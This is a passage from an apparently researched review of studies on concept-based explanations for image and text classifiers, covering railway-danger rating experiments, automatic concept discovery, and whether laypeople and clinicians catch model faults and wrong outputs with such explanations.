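The number of concepts had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they had told people to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty showed up as extra time. They also kept only people who passed practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits. Explanations with many new concepts might well have caused errors among the people they excluded. Participants were mostly more satisfied with explanations they could use faster, but they were online workers who earned more per hour by finishing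 sooner.

Later researchers have mostly followed the advice to show few concepts rather than testing it again. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby and colleagues put the concepts in a scrollable list so that people saw fewer at first. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) limited their models to six concepts for the same reason.

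### Precise pictures of danger

None of these studies tested whether people recognise a concept that is too specific. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, came closer with an imaginary system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each photograph, 33 participants saw the system's verdict and then five fragments of other pictures that supposedly activated the system in a similar way. They then rated how well the system had performed, from 0 to 100.

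Müller chose the fragments by hand so that they matched the photograph in different respects. The examples in this table are for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks:

| What the fragments had in common with the photograph | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Action and position | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Position, with varied actions | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
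| Position, with the same wrong action each time | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Action, with varied positions | People walking on, beside and away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

The second row shows a system that has apparently learned the more general concept "being on the tracks", which should make it more reliable than one that recognises only people walking there. Müller expected participants to rate this system as highly as the one in the first row, but they rated it lower. They did not reliably distinguish it from the system in the third row, which had apparently mistaken walking for standing.

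Some participants may not have noticed the actions. Participants wrote a short label for each set of fragments, and 77% of the labels mentioned the position relative to the tracks, while 39% mentioned an action. Other participants noticed the variety and disliked it, complaining that fragments were too different from each other or didn't match the photograph closely enough. Nobody complained that a match was too close.

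Participants' agreement with the verdict affected their ratings even more than the fragments. When the system called a scene dangerous and they agreed, their ratings averaged 44.3 even if the fragments shared only a detail such as clothing. When they disagreed, their ratings averaged only 40.7 even with the most precise fragments. For the verdict "not dangerous", the corresponding figures were 50.5 and 33.1. Müller had told participants they could weigh the verdict and the explanation as they liked, so these ratings are not mistakes. But an overseer who judged a system this way could easily approve one that gives right answers for bad reasons, like the models that rely on watermarks.

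Viewers also have to work out from the pictures how general a concept is. Müller suggests that adding the phrase "being on tracks" might help people see what varied fragments have in common. If so, people may prefer precise pictures partly because the pictures come without words.

### The background that few people minded

Actions can matter to safety, so participants had some reason to want them represented exactly. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore added something that had no bearing on danger, the background of the scene. They showed 59 people photographs from a railway testing facility, each with a verdict and five similar pictures. For every feature, the five pictures either all matched the photograph or only two or three of them did. The ratings again ran from 0 to 100:

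| Feature | All five pictures match | Only two or three match |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the system higher when it kept to the three relevant features, as they should. Whether the background matched or varied made little difference to their ratings, and that small difference could be due to chance. Forty of the 59 people rated the two kinds of background within five points of each other, so the average did not hide two large groups with opposite views. Of the rest, 14 preferred matching backgrounds and 5 preferred varied ones.

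A careful overseer would belong with the five. If a system ignores the background, the pictures it treats as similar should have varied backgrounds. If they all have the same background, the system's concept may be "person close to the tracks in front of these trees" instead of "person close to the tracks", and the system could miss someone in the same danger at another station.

When all five pictures in an explanation share a background, how suspicious the overseer should be depends on how common that background is in the collection. Suppose half of the collection has the background and the system ignores it. The chance that all five pictures have it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a complete match is good evidence that the system uses the background. If nine-tenths of the collection has it, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the match means very little. An overseer who sees only the five pictures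 can't distinguish these cases, because the explanation leaves out how common the background is.

People were more lenient when the system's fault was more serious. When all three relevant features matched, the background made no difference to the ratings. This resembles overfitting, in which a model uses irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. When the action matched but distance and direction varied, people gave higher ratings if the background also matched. This is closer to shortcut learning, in which a model uses irrelevant details instead of relevant ones. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted the system to get at least something right.

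Lack of information is an unlikely explanation, because an instruction video had warned everyone that pictures can be too similar and that the system might then fail to recognise other scenes. But the video used a dog as its example, and people may not have applied the lesson to railways. Müller and Klausing offer another explanation. Judging what the system had learned is hard, so people may have answered the easier question of whether each feature mattered to danger, and ignored the background because it didn't.

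These ratings measure only preference. Participants did not have to name a fault, so some may have noticed the repeated background and decided it was harmless. They were also novices judging an imaginary system. Still, an overseer who notices such a sign but gives it no weight is unlikely to act on it. Real cases would also be harder, because the pictures might share only sunny weather or a rural setting rather than the same scene.

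The result shows a danger in the general preference for concrete explanations. Extra detail in a story about a landslide may just be unnecessary, but in a description of what a classifier responds to, it can be a sign of a fault in the classifier.

### Faults that people can point to

Other experiments were more encouraging. Müller and Klausing cite four studies as evidence that explanations of this kind can help people detect biased models, including models that rely on the background. But one of the four, by Adebayo and colleagues, is titled *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, so the support is not uniform.

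Furby and colleagues also describe mixed results. In two studies, people worked with models given images in which some concepts no longer appeared together as they had in training. They looked at the concepts each model used and chose which ones to remove. This improved the models more than removing concepts at random, and nearly as much as automatic methods. In other studies, which tested different types of explanation for finding bias or predicting outputs, concept explanations did relatively badly.

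Müller and Klausing think the successes depended on faults that were easy to isolate. A watermark on an X-ray fits into a small patch of the image, so an explanation can show that patch alone, and almost anyone will conclude that a watermark is not a sign of disease. Distance from the tracks is a relation between two things, so the pictures have to show the whole scene. The viewer must then follow several features at once, notice which one never changes, and decide whether it should.

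Methods that find concepts automatically increasingly aim for image patches that people can recognise. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) improves on multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD). The new version first uses a separate program to cut photographs into segments, such as a wheel or a patch of grass. It then runs each segment through the classifier with the rest of the picture masked out, and groups segments that produce similar activity.

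Each group becomes a concept. A concept activation vector represents a concept as a single direction in the model's activity, but this method allows several directions, which is why it is called multi-dimensional. The classifier's final step only multiplies and adds, so the method can split the score for a class into one part for each concept and a remainder that no concept covers:

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

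Suppose a zebra score of 10 consists of 5 for stripes, 2 for legs, 1 for grass and a remainder of 2 that doesn't match any named concept. An overseer should check the remainder too, because a fault could lie there.

Grobrügge and colleagues tested the concepts on 41 people. Each question highlighted part of a picture and asked which of five groups of segments it belonged to. The researchers compared their method with the original MCD and with ACE, an older method that also cuts pictures into segments:

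| Method | Parts matched to the right group | Concepts people recognised | Concepts recognised and described distinctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| Original MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

With the original MCD, people recognised half of the concepts but often couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, Rosch's students could easily picture kinds of chair but could hardly distinguish them by their attributes. Familiar concepts can therefore still be too fine-grained to be useful.

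The new method also found a fault, because one of its concepts for "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs up for the camera. But the researchers reported this themselves, and they never asked participants to look for faults. *ConEx* (2026) describes a similar test with 58 people, which also measures whether they can recognise and match concepts. High scores on such tests mean that people could notice the hands if they looked, but the tests don't measure whether people would object to them.

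Cutting pictures into recognisable segments probably also limits which faults the method can show. It can isolate hands or a ruler, but not the distance between a person and a railway track or the lighting of a whole photograph, because no single segment contains either. If a classifier relied on lighting, the method might produce groups of ordinary-looking skin patches, and a dermatologist would have to notice what they had in common, as with the railway backgrounds.

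People who notice an odd concept still have to decide whether it is a fault. This is easy when the concept is a hand or a frog. But in medicine, according to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a model's unusual behaviour can also reflect a valid clinical sign that the model seldom uses, so specialists often have to inspect such cases. A layperson might mistake a rare pigment pattern for an artefact, or the reverse.

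### Catching wrong answers

Overseers also need to catch wrong outputs, and concept explanations have had some success in helping them do this. Bogani and colleagues had 363 people decide whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. One group worked alone, and a second saw a model's verdict. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". A fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch the verdict change. Each person judged ten emails, and the model was wrong about two of them.

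People working alone were right 76% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw the verdict and 83% for each group that saw concepts. The groups that saw the verdict or concepts did not differ reliably from one another. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only the verdict were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw the concepts but could not change them. Judging by the overall figures, both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right. The concepts therefore seem to have helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

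In a second study, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow with the help of concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept explanations help only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use the controls. They also found that people who could change concepts did so mainly when the model had detected them wrongly, which is how a concept bottleneck model is supposed to be used.

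The need for easily identified concepts fits the evidence for the basic level, since people can look for a striped chest but have to interpret an email to find time pressure in it. However, the two studies also differed in subject, difficulty and familiarity. Neither compared a general version of a concept with a specific one, so they can't show which level helps people catch more errors.

Experts gained less in a similar test. Furby and colleagues had 12 dermatology clinicians diagnose ten images with a model that was right about seven of them. The model displayed clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", which the clinicians could adjust with sliders. Seven of the 12 made 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis.

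In a companion study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from either a good model or a deliberately weakened one. They made about two-thirds of their adjustments to the weakened model, so they apparently sensed something was wrong with it. Across the two studies, concepts made people's decisions agree more closely with the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Adjusting the concepts often increased people's trust, which was sometimes misplaced.

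Furby's team found that showing concepts had much the same effect on accuracy whether or not people could adjust them, whereas Bogani's team considers the ability to adjust them important. The blackjack study had eight groups of about 13 players, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Agreement with a model is also a poor measure of oversight, because it rises whether people accept good advice or bad.

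### What clinicians do with the explanations they like

Physicians' preference for a type of explanation doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors with it. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians on several ways to explain a diagnosis from a medical image. The physicians preferred a written report combined with boxes marking the relevant areas, which they rated best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure doesn't show that the preferred format misled them more than the others did.

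Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues in which overly detailed explanations from a clinical support system increased trust but also made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust. A designer who asked clinicians which version they trusted more would probably have chosen the detailed one.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reviews clinical studies and concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations made laypeople more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting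 wrong advice.

Part of the difference may lie in how people use an explanation. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) analysed screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians using an AI assistant that predicts patients' risks. The seniors moved back and forth along the patient's timeline and checked individual measurements against the prediction. The juniors mostly relied on the assistant's ready-made summary to organise their thinking. Three juniors are too few to support a general claim, but the pattern suggests that when an explanation keeps its detail behind a summary, the people who most need that detail to find a fault may be the least likely to open it.
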